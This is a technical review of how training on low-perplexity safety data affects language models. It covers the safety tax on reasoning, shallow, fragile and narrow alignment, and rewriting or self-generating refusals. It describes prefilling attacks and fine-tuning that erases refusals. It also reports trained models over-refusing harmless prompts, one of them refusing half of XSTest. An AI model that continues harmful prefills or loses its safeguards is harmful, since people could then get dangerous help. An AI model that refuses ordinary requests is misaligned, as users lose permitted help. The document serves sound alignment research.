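# Low-perplexity safety data and the depth and durability of alignment

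## Perplexity, safety training and what can be lost

In safety training, developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests. This usually happens after pretraining, when the model has already learned from a very large body of text to continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. The training data consists mostly of requests paired with the responses the developers want. Those responses can come from people, a stronger model, or the model being trained.

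The source of the responses used in safety training affects how much the model's other abilities suffer. Safety training often lowers a model's performance at mathematics and other reasoning, but several research groups report a smaller loss when the model already gave the responses a high probability. Perplexity is the standard measure of that probability, and it is low when the probability is high, so safety examples with such responses are called low-perplexity safety data. Training on them changes the model little, which is their appeal, but it may also make the model only slightly safer.

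### How a language model scores text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. To score existing text, one looks up the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it.

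Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a response y of T tokens to a request x, it is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Calculating perplexity means taking the natural logarithm of each token's probability, averaging over the response, changing the sign and exponentiating. The lowest possible value is 1, which requires a probability of 1 at every token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options at each step has a perplexity of k.

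In an invented example, a model gives the refusal "I cannot help with that", treated as five tokens, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0576, the average negative logarithm is 0.571, and the perplexity is about 1.77. If a model more inclined to comply gives the opening "I" a probability of only 0.02 and the other four tokens the same probabilities as before, the perplexity rises to 3.37. The same improbable opening has little effect on the perplexity of a long response. In a 200-token refusal where every other token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.13, against 1.11 if the opening also has a probability of 0.9. A long response can therefore have a low perplexity even when the one token where the model turns towards refusing or complying is very unlikely.

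Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to measure it. For safety data, the relevant model is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before safety training. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of two sets of safety data under Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model. The model's own responses had a perplexity of 1.55, while STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35.

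### Fine-tuning, KL divergence and on-policy training

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of safety training, developers take a fixed set of requests and responses and adjust the model's weights to reduce the negative log-probability of the tokens in each response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this equivalently as training toward a target distribution that, at every position, assigns probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to all others. The average loss per token is the logarithm of the example's perplexity under the current model, so low-perplexity data has a low loss at the start of training.

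To measure how far one probability distribution lies from another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v, and the result is zero when the distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order in which the two models are compared. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal half the time and with compliance the other half, while the trained model opens with a refusal nine times in ten. The divergence of the trained model from the reference model is 0.37, and that of the reference model from the trained model is 0.51. Papers differ in which direction they report.

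Lee and colleagues use an identity that relates perplexity to KL divergence. For responses drawn from some source, the expected negative log-probability under the reference model equals the entropy of the source (roughly, how varied its responses are) plus the KL divergence of the source from the reference model. A low average perplexity therefore implies that the source is close to the reference model per token, but a high one may come from either a distant source or a varied one. How far the trained model ends up from the reference model also depends on the learning rate and the amount of training.

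On-policy training samples responses from the current version of the model as it changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that a fixed dataset is off-policy even if the model wrote all of it. Their method uses self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs or predictions. The model answers a request, and a frozen copy with an extra safety instruction in its prompt supplies a target distribution at each token of that answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the sampling, which determines which partial responses receive feedback, from the divergence, which determines how training pulls the model's distribution and the target together at those points.

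### Two kinds of forgetting

Training can damage what a model learned earlier. Later training can weaken a model's safety, and safety training can weaken its other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) named the second effect, which it studied in large reasoning models, models that write out a chain of working before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from J(θ₀), measured just before safety training, to J(θ), measured after it, or zero if performance does not fall. The drop can be severe. In one experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

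In the other case, the model forgets its safety training. Someone trains a safety-trained model further for their own purposes, and it then answers requests it used to refuse. The later data may include harmful answers, but Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, describe how fine-tuning on benign data, such as mathematics problems, can also undo earlier safety training. They measure the loss as the rise in attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, after the later fine-tuning.

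Papers use the term ASR slightly differently. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use it only for tests that include an attack, and call the rate without an attack the harmfulness rate. Shang and colleagues also use ASR for plain requests. An automatic judge usually decides what counts as harmful. The judge and the list of requests differ from paper to paper, so small differences between papers' results mean little.

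A reasoning model can go through both kinds of forgetting in turn. Training in reasoning weakens its safety, and repairing the safety then weakens its reasoning, a pattern that Lee and colleagues call a "two-sided regression". One remedy may not work for both, because the safety tax depends on how much safety training disturbs what the model had already learned, while the durability of safety depends on how much of the safety training survives later training. Gentle safety training could plausibly reduce the tax but leave durability unchanged or make it worse.

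### Shallow, fragile and narrow

Safe behaviour can look good on an ordinary test and still be defective in at least three ways, which researchers do not always distinguish.

Alignment is shallow when safety training has changed mainly the first few tokens of the response. Measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma by Qi and colleagues suggested that such training was common. They give an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to 0 but leaves the probability of everything after that token at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so testing with plain requests doesn't reveal the problem. It can be revealed by a prefilling attack, in which the tester places the opening of a harmful answer in the model's own response, lets the model continue, and records the ASR as the opening grows longer.

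Fragile alignment is safe behaviour that a small amount of further training removes. Researchers test for it by doing that training. Shang and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compare the average ASR on four collections of harmful requests before and after. Results for benign and harmful training data need to be reported separately, because a model may stay safe after training on one but not the other. Shang and colleagues also use the word "shallow" for safety that never became part of the model's deeper representations and that later updates overwrite. This sense of "shallow" offers an explanation for fragility and is separate from how many tokens of a response the safety training has affected.

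Alignment is narrow when a model behaves safely only on requests like those in its training data. The cause is poor coverage, where coverage is the range of requests and partial responses for which the data provides guidance. The prefilling test deals with partial responses, so "narrow" here refers to requests. Researchers test for narrowness with unfamiliar harmful requests, which either involve a type of harm missing from the data or disguise a familiar one. Whether a request is unfamiliar depends on the training set. Xie and colleagues test on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. The standard recipe that Shang and colleagues apply includes the same collection in its training data, so a good score on WildJailbreak would be much weaker evidence of broad alignment for a model trained with that recipe.

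It is possible to imagine a model with each defect alone:

- **Only shallow.** The model opens with a refusal whenever a request is harmful, however it is worded, and later training on other tasks leaves that habit in place. But put "Sure, step one is" at the start of its response and it carries on to step two.
- **Only fragile.** The model refuses in every setting and turns back to a refusal from any harmful opening. After an afternoon's training on school arithmetic it complies with everything.
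- **Only narrow.** The safety data covered weapons and drugs. On those subjects the model refuses, recovers from harmful openings and goes on doing so through a great deal of later training. Asked for a letter that will trick a pensioner out of her savings, it writes one.

The tests can distinguish these models only if each test changes one condition and holds the other two fixed. For example, the narrow model would fail a prefilling test on unfamiliar requests because the requests are unfamiliar rather than because of the prefilling.

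In real models, deeper alignment can also be more durable, but it can still be fragile. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The resulting model withstood nearly all prefilling attacks and lost less safety under benign fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

### Three ways to obtain likely data

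Developers can select low-perplexity responses from a pool, have the model rewrite existing ones, or have it generate new ones.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gather responses to each instruction from several models and select the one to which the model being trained gives the highest probability. They test this on coding, mathematics and general instructions, not safety. Xie and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite another model's safety reasoning and answer in its own words, and use the original where the new version is too long or starts commenting on the task. Lee and colleagues generate responses with the reference model. They tell it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, sample a response, and keep it if a separate safety classifier accepts it. They then train on the response without that added instruction.

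There is little reason to expect all of these methods to give the same results. Selection can't reach a lower perplexity than the best candidate in the pool, and the content still comes from elsewhere. The results also depend a good deal on what is selected. Zhang and colleagues choose among responses and keep every instruction, whereas a filter on whole examples would discard requests for which a safe response is improbable, which are where the model most needs training. Rewriting changes the phrasing but keeps another model's decision about what to refuse. The new wording was likely when the original response was in the prompt, but it may be less likely given the request alone.

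Generation can only bring out behaviour the model can already produce, and the filter then determines which requests remain. In a comparison without the refusal instruction, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 0.77 probability of passing this filter, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 0.03 probability. After training on the remaining data, Qwen3-8B scored slightly worse on their combined safety measure than before (21.3% against 19.6%, where lower is better).

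Some evidence from outside safety also suggests that perplexity does not fully explain how fine-tuning affects a model. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained models on three versions of the answers to a set of programming problems. Under Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average perplexity was 4.83 for the original answers, 1.69 for rephrased ones and 1.16 for self-generated ones. Training that model on the original answers cut its performance on other tasks by 34.7%. The rephrased answers cut it by only 5.3% but made the model 9.6% worse at the programming task, while the self-generated answers slightly improved both. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rephrased answers caused less forgetting than the self-generated ones.

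High probability under the reference model, a small KL divergence from it, and on-policy sampling seem to limit forgetting, but how closely they track it is disputed. *RL's Razor* (2025) presents KL divergence on the new task as a strong predictor of forgetting, whereas *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52. The same properties could plausibly also make safe behaviour shallow, fragile or narrow. It could be shallow because a model that already tends to refuse will seldom generate a response that begins harmfully and then recovers, so its own data may contain no examples of recovery. It could be fragile because a small change to the weights may be easy to reverse, and narrow because the requests most likely to pass a filter on the model's own responses are those it already handles well. These are conjectures about different failures, and evidence for one is not evidence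 for the others.

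## Why likely data causes less forgetting

The simplest reason to expect low-perplexity data to cause less forgetting is that, under the loss formula, tokens to which the model already assigns high probability produce small updates.

### The gradient on a single token

At each position in a text, the model computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

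p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

If the training example has token y at that position, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Now take the derivative with respect to one score, z(v). The term −z(y) contributes −1 if v is the target token and 0 if it isn't. The logarithm contributes exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)), which is p(v). Together they give

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1[v = y]

where 1[v = y] equals 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the "one-hot" target distribution. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way. The target's score rises in proportion to 1 − p(y), and every other score falls in proportion to that token's probability.

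The gradient on a target's score is −0.1 when the target has a probability of 0.9, and −0.99, about ten times as large, when it has a probability of 0.01. If the vocabulary has only two tokens and one training step subtracts the gradient from the scores, the likely target goes from 0.9 to 0.917 and the unlikely one from 0.01 to 0.068. The smaller update disturbs the model less but also teaches it less, and a target that already has a probability of 1 has no effect.

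As the target becomes less likely, the gradient levels off but the loss keeps rising. Targets with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 have losses of 4.6 and 9.2, but almost identical gradients on their own scores. A few very unlikely tokens can therefore raise a dataset's perplexity more than they raise the size of the updates.

Training adjusts weights, not scores, so the chain rule adds a factor for how strongly each weight affects each score:

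∇L = Σᵥ (p(v) − 1[v = y]) · ∇z(v)

A small gradient on the scores usually means a small gradient on the weights, but the ratio between the two can vary a good deal between tokens. How far the weights move also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual one for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so small gradients that keep pointing the same way can still move the weights a fair distance.

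### What a model can learn from its own samples

Suppose the model generates its own training responses and nobody filters them. Averaged over the responses the model might produce, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

E[∇log p(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) · ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same cancellation happens at each token. Token v turns up as the target with probability p(v), so the average of p(v) − 1[v = y] is p(v) − p(v).

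Individual training steps still change the weights, because a batch contains only a few samples, and these changes make the weights drift at random. If the dataset is fixed, the average gradient then pulls the model back towards the one that wrote the data. The result also requires sampling from the model's actual probabilities. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that favours likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at this temperature picks the likelier one 96% of the time, so training on the samples makes likely tokens even more likely.

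Any further lesson has to come from whatever makes the training responses differ from the model's own distribution. One possibility is a filter. If it accepts a share a of the model's responses to a request, each accepted response has probability p(y | x)/a in the filtered data, and the average gradient over the accepted responses is

Σ (p(y | x)/a) · ∇log p(y | x) = ∇a / a = ∇log a

Training on the filtered responses raises the probability of passing the filter. The KL divergence of the filtered responses from the model is log(1/a), where a is the fraction of responses the filter accepts. This is 0.05 if the filter accepts 95% of responses, 0.69 if it accepts half and 4.6 if it accepts one in a hundred. These figures are for the whole response, so over 200 tokens even 4.6 averages only 0.023 per token. *RL's Razor* proves that, by this measure, no distribution that always passes the filter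 is closer to the model than the filtered one. Discarding the model's failures therefore gives the least disruptive target for a given filter. If the model almost never fails, training on that target teaches it almost nothing, because the target is nearly the same as the model's existing distribution.

A model can also learn from an instruction that is in its prompt while it writes the responses but not while it trains on them. At each position, the average gradient on a token's score is then the token's probability without the instruction minus its probability with it, so only tokens whose probability depends on the instruction contribute. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) shows this with feedback instead of an instruction. The model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, receives the feedback "Don't include n", and recomputes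 the token probabilities of its original answer with the feedback in the prompt. The probabilities of a few tokens drop and the rest hardly change, so training on the difference concentrates the update on the mistake.

Training with a separate teacher model works the same way, except that the teacher's probabilities replace those the model gives when it has the instruction. The teacher can provide knowledge the model lacks, but it will also differ from the model in phrasing, layout and habits of reasoning, and each of those differences also produces a gradient.

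### Experiments on unlikely tokens

Wu and colleagues tested how much unlikely tokens in training data affect performance. They trained models on one task, either Python programming or competition mathematics, and tested them on that task and four others. To create self-generated training data, they sampled up to 32 answers per problem from the model and kept correct ones. When Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on human-written mathematics solutions, its score fell by 17.8% on mathematics and by an average of 14.1% on the other tasks. When it trained on its own correct solutions, its mathematics score rose by 9.6% and its scores on the other tasks stayed level.

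Self-generated answers differ from human ones in more than perplexity, so the researchers also kept the human answers and masked the unlikely tokens. A masked token stays in the text as context for later tokens, but it has no loss of its own. They masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4, which removed 20–24% of tokens. For Llama on mathematics, this was nearly as good as self-generated data: a gain of 6.4% on the task and a loss of 0.3% elsewhere. They then varied the choice of tokens with Gemma 2 2B, trained on programming:

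| Tokens masked | Change on other tasks | Change on programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The most likely quarter | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 (24% of tokens) | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below one in a thousand removed most of the forgetting, as one would expect if improbable tokens cause it. Masking the most likely quarter of tokens also reduced forgetting, from 38.2% to 7.9%. This is harder to explain, because those tokens have almost no gradient and leaving them out should change very little. The unmasked run probably went badly, perhaps because the learning rate was too high. When the researchers cut that rate by a factor of 200, the model forgot only 4.7% without any masking.

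The runs also differ in how much the models learned. Ordinary training made the models worse at the task they were training on, and the masked run with no forgetting in the table also learned nothing. So the experiment shows that masking prevented damage, but it can't show how much forgetting comes with a given amount of learning.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model that handles images and text. Training the model on its own reasoning caused less forgetting than training it on GPT-4o's reasoning, which had a higher perplexity.

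*MIXSD* (2026) applies the hypothesis to single tokens, proposing that a model can learn a likely token with little change to its weights, whereas an unlikely token forces changes in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour. The method tests this by teaching the model invented facts, which it can't already know. At each position in the training text, the reference model proposes one token with the fact in its prompt and another without it. The text uses the second token with probability λ and the first otherwise. By the argument above, the tokens proposed without the fact have an average gradient of zero at the start of training, and later they keep the model near its starting point.

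Mixing cut the share of very unlikely tokens, those with a probability below about 1 in 3,000, from 27–42% in the original answers to 4–8% at λ = 0.3. Qwen3-4B learned almost all the facts from the original answers, but its average score on five general tests fell from 82.6% to 43.2%. When trained on responses written entirely with the fact in the prompt (λ = 0), it recalled 99% of the facts and scored 76.4%. At λ = 0.7, it scored 79.9% but recalled only 85% of the facts.

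The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fit the pattern less neatly. After training on responses written with the fact in the prompt, it averaged 8.6% on the general tests, compared with 14.3% after training on the original answers. Only mixing in tokens proposed without the fact in the prompt helped. Having a model write its own training data is therefore not always enough to prevent forgetting.

### Distance from the reference model

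Training on likely tokens might cause less forgetting because it changes the weights less. Wu and colleagues found some support for this in Llama, whose weights changed by 17.75 after training on human-written programs, 6.53 after training on its own programs and 0.55 with masking. The results for Gemma are evidence against this explanation. Training on rephrased answers changed Gemma's weights slightly more than training on the originals did (5.78 against 5.69), but its performance on other tasks fell by 3.2% instead of 38.2%.

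The direction of the weight change seems to matter more than its size. *MIXSD* compares about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes, and the size of the change correlated only weakly with forgetting (0.34, 0.02 and 0.10). A measure of whether the change fell on sensitive weights, those whose adjustment most affects the model's predictions on general tasks, correlated more strongly (0.56, 0.82 and 0.57). This fits the hypothesis about disruptive directions, although identifying the sensitive weights requires examples of the abilities at risk.

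*RL's Razor* relates forgetting to changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. In a small test problem, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many equally good solutions at different distances from the original network. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had previously learned to classify. The KL divergence of the original network from the trained one, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34–58%. For language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

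The result most relevant to fixed safety datasets comes from the same digit problem. The researchers found the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions and trained on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did under on-policy reinforcement learning, so on-policy sampling was unnecessary when the fixed targets were close enough. In language models, on-policy sampling was one way to stay close to the original model. On science questions, repeatedly sampling from the current model and training on its correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning.

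However, a small change in a model's predictions on the training task doesn't guarantee a small change on other tasks. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained models on mathematics with several on-policy methods and tested them on seven other tasks. They measured changes in prediction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. When Qwen2.5-7B generated responses and learned from a larger model's predictions on them, its own predictions on mathematics changed less than a sixth as much as under reinforcement learning, but its predictions on the other tasks changed about three times as much. Its accuracy on those tasks fell by 2.7 points, whereas it rose by 0.2 points under reinforcement learning. The larger model differed from Qwen2.5-7B in many ways unrelated to mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B may have absorbed some of those differences.

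Perplexity under the reference model also can't measure how much training will change the model's behaviour on requests outside the training data, because it depends only on the training requests and responses.

### Forgetting at equal learning

A model that learns less will generally forget less, so a fair comparison of training methods must account for how much each model learned. *RL's Razor* trains dozens of models with different settings and compares the best performance each method retains on old tasks at each level of performance on the new task. On mathematics, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning preserved more old-task performance than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of new-task performance.

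Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that comparisons of this kind have often exaggerated the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers tend to choose the learning rate that scores best on the new task, but one that scores slightly lower can cause far less forgetting. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the new task by about 1 point and preserved 9.3 points on the old ones. Joshi and colleagues then compared ordinary fine-tuning with an on-policy form of self-distillation, in which a slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct answer in its prompt and corrects the model's own attempts. They chose each method's settings by the sum of its gain on the new task and its change on old ones.

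The table shows their results alongside two from *MIXSD* in which both methods taught nearly the same number of facts. All figures are in percentage points, and the self-distillation column includes results from training on text that the model wrote in advance.

| Task and model | Gain, ordinary fine-tuning | Gain, self-distillation | Loss elsewhere, ordinary fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere, self-distillation |
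|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B (*MIXSD*) | 99 | 100 | 42.2 | 16.6 |
| Invented facts, Qwen3-8B (*MIXSD*) | 100 | 97 | 26.1 | none |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-7B (Joshi and colleagues) | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B (Joshi and colleagues) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam, Qwen2.5-7B (Joshi and colleagues) | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

After careful tuning, self-distillation has a clear advantage only on the bar exam. With losses limited to 3 points, it gains 18.5 points there, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. The much larger differences for invented facts could mean that unfamiliar facts are harder to learn without forgetting, or that a gentler run of ordinary fine-tuning would have done better. The trade-off curves in *MIXSD* don't distinguish between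 these explanations, because they follow each run through its training steps.

Joshi and colleagues did not vary the perplexity of the training data, so their results don't refute the unlikely-token explanation. But they suggest that likely data helps partly by protecting against a badly chosen learning rate. A developer who tunes for retention as well as gain may see a smaller benefit than the experiments with fixed settings imply.

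Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, reached a more favourable view of self-distillation from 1,200 training runs on two models. They measured each run's gain on a new task separately from its loss on general tests. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same reference answers by ordinary fine-tuning at seven learning rates. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation kept more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning at the same gain in 17 of 20 comparisons, and with the smaller Ministral 3 3B in 14 of 20. But ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest gain in nearly every case, though the models lost 3 to 21 points of general ability. A developer who needs the largest possible change in behaviour might still prefer ordinary fine-tuning.

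Two of the five tasks contradicted what the models already did. One required arithmetic in base nine without any mention of it in the prompt. On these two tasks, the models gained a median of 8 points more when the responses came from the copy with the answer in its prompt than when they came from the model in training. General ability differed by less than a point between the two sources. A model's own attempts rarely reach the points where it would have to behave differently, so correcting them teaches it less. Teaching refusal to a model that usually complies is plausibly more like these two tasks than the three that refined existing skills.

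*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why self-distillation would preserve old abilities. It represents reasoning as a path through a graph, with easy moves inside clusters of similar states and hard moves between clusters. In its version of self-distillation, a hint names the hard moves on one correct path, and training changes the model only at the states where those moves begin, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a full path changes the model at every state on that path. If a later task uses some of the same states but leaves them by different moves, ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of the conflicting old paths towards zero. Under self-distillation, the probability of each hard move learned for the old task never falls.

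The theoretical result depends heavily on its assumptions. Tasks in the theory can conflict only over easy moves, which the hints never affect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability, self-distillation preserved its algebra skills and ordinary fine-tuning did not. But each hint changed the target at only one branching point, and the researchers capped the size of that change. Ordinary fine-tuning on those branching points alone would have shown whether the benefit came from self-distillation or from training on so few steps.

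The theory also predicts two drawbacks of leaving most of the model unchanged. Self-distillation preserves the reference model's mistakes on easy moves, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can correct them. Self-distillation can also leave regions of the graph untrained. If the model's own attempts almost never enter a region, it can succeed nearly every time from the usual starting point but still fail when started inside that region, as could happen with a prefilled response. In the theory, the amount of training needed to prevent this grows at least in proportion to how rarely the model enters the region on its own.

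## Safety data that the model rewrites or generates

Most of the experiments on forgetting so far used programming, mathematics or invented facts. For safety data, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite refusals from other sources, and Lee and colleagues had it write its own. Both methods usually reduced the safety tax, by up to 30 points but sometimes by almost nothing. Much of that variation seems to come from how aggressively the researchers trained, which makes it harder to attribute the tax to high-perplexity text alone.

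### Rewriting other models' refusals

Xie and colleagues' method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), starts with an existing safety dataset in which each example has a request, reasoning and an answer. The model that will later be trained on the data is given only the reasoning, with an instruction such as "Express this reasoning in your own words", and writes a new version. It then does the same for the answer. Neither prompt includes the request.

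The original text replaces any new version that reaches 5,000 tokens or contains a phrase such as "here's a rewrite". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the requests and the resulting text.

The researchers tried this on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal replaces the reasoning in every example with the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" Each STAR-1 example has several paragraphs of reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, works through a safety policy. The reasoning in R1-ACT always restates the problem, judges whether it is harmful, and then either stops or goes on to help.

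Rewriting changes some examples more than others. In a DirectRefusal example about selling cannabis online, the stock sentence became "For safety, I must not answer this question." A STAR-1 example about breaking into a gun safe changed much more. The original reasoning reads like someone thinking aloud and begins "Okay, so the user is asking", while the new version is a brief summary with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". Those labels echo the rewriting instruction, which asked the model to keep the same safety decision and response plan. A model that saw only the request would probably not reason in that form, so rewriting can introduce unusual features that the original text didn't have.

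The table gives the main results as percentages. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The last two columns show how often the model responded safely to 250 requests from WildJailbreak, many of which are worded to hide their purpose. The reasoning tests for the 32B model were slightly different.

| Model and safety data | Reasoning before training | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, DGR | WildJailbreak, original data | WildJailbreak, DGR |
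|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

DGR reduced the tax in every row but never eliminated it. The 7B model's loss shrank from 39 points to 9 on DirectRefusal data, but only from 17 to 14 on STAR-1.

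The WildJailbreak results give some support to the worry that gentler data makes safety narrower. With DirectRefusal data, unsafe responses out of 250 rose from 3 to 22 for the 7B model and from 21 to 45 for the 32B model. Both increases are too large to be due to chance. On two sets of plainer harmful requests, the 7B model's safety fell by only 1 point, so most of the damage was on disguised requests. The improvement on STAR-1, from 11 unsafe responses to 7, could easily be luck, although the rate of harmful responses also fell from 17.1% to 4.8% on a separate set of 1,000 requests.

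The high scores after ordinary training may also be partly due to over-refusal. After training on 1,000 original DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B went from refusing none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous, to refusing 50.2% of them. A model that refuses this often will naturally do well on disguised harmful prompts. DGR may have made the model better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, which would make part of the drop on WildJailbreak an acceptable tradeoff, but the over-refusal results seem to cover only ordinary training.

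Training on rewritten data doesn't always reduce safety on WildJailbreak. Xie and colleagues also trained the 7B model on rewritten DirectRefusal data at a fifth of the earlier learning rate, using a low-rank adapter, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small number of added ones. This model handled 97.2% of the WildJailbreak requests safely and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before training. This is the best result in the paper, but it lacks a useful comparison, because training on the original data in the same way didn't change the model's scores on any of the three refusal tests and so apparently had no effect. This is puzzling, since unlikely text should produce larger gradients than likely text.

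### What rewriting changes besides likelihood

Xie and colleagues attribute the tax to the gap between the safety data and the model's own distribution. To test this, they fixed the training set at 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten. In another experiment, which used only original examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600.

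The two experiments appear to share one configuration, 600 original examples, but its reported accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Individual runs may therefore vary by more than 10 points. Variation of that size could explain the 3-point gain on STAR-1 in the main results, but it is too small to explain the 37-point rise with rewriting.

DGR's measure of distance also differs from perplexity, because it compares outputs after training instead of measuring how likely the training data was beforehand. DGR compared each trained model's responses to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the model's responses before training, using shared wording and similarity of meaning. Models trained on more rewritten data gave responses closer to the original ones and solved more problems.

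It also nearly measures the tax twice. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models kept giving stock refusals to harmless prompts, and they say this is why the wording of the outputs overlapped so little. If a model responds to an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question", both its similarity score and its accuracy fall, even if it can still do algebra. Some of the tax on DirectRefusal data could plausibly come from models refusing harmless prompts.

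DGR's gains may also come from reducing repetition. It gained 30 points on DirectRefusal and 21 on R1-ACT, which both use fixed phrases throughout, but only 3 on STAR-1, where the reasoning varies between examples. Rewriting presumably turned one sentence repeated a thousand times into many different sentences, and this variety might have helped even if the new sentences were no more likely under the target model than the old one. Paraphrasing the same data with an unrelated model would separate the two effects, because the paraphrases would be just as varied but less like the target model's own writing.

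### Generating refusals with a temporary instruction

In ThinkSafe, a method by Lee and colleagues, the model writes its own refusals with a temporary instruction in the prompt. The requests come from SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 requests. ThinkSafe discards the dataset's original responses, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. For a harmful request, the added instruction is "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." For a harmless request, the prompt contains only the request. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, filters both kinds of response.

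The classifier rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests and 4.84% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These models could already refuse almost any harmful request when told to.

The reason for preferring the model's own responses is a lemma that matches the earlier result from *RL's Razor*: once filtered, they are the safe target nearest to the model. To see what any other choice costs, let p(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, a the share of responses the classifier accepts, and p⁺(y) = p(y)/a the filtered distribution. For any distribution q that contains only accepted responses, the KL divergence from the reference model is

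D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / (a · p⁺(y)) ) = D(q ‖ p⁺) + log(1/a)

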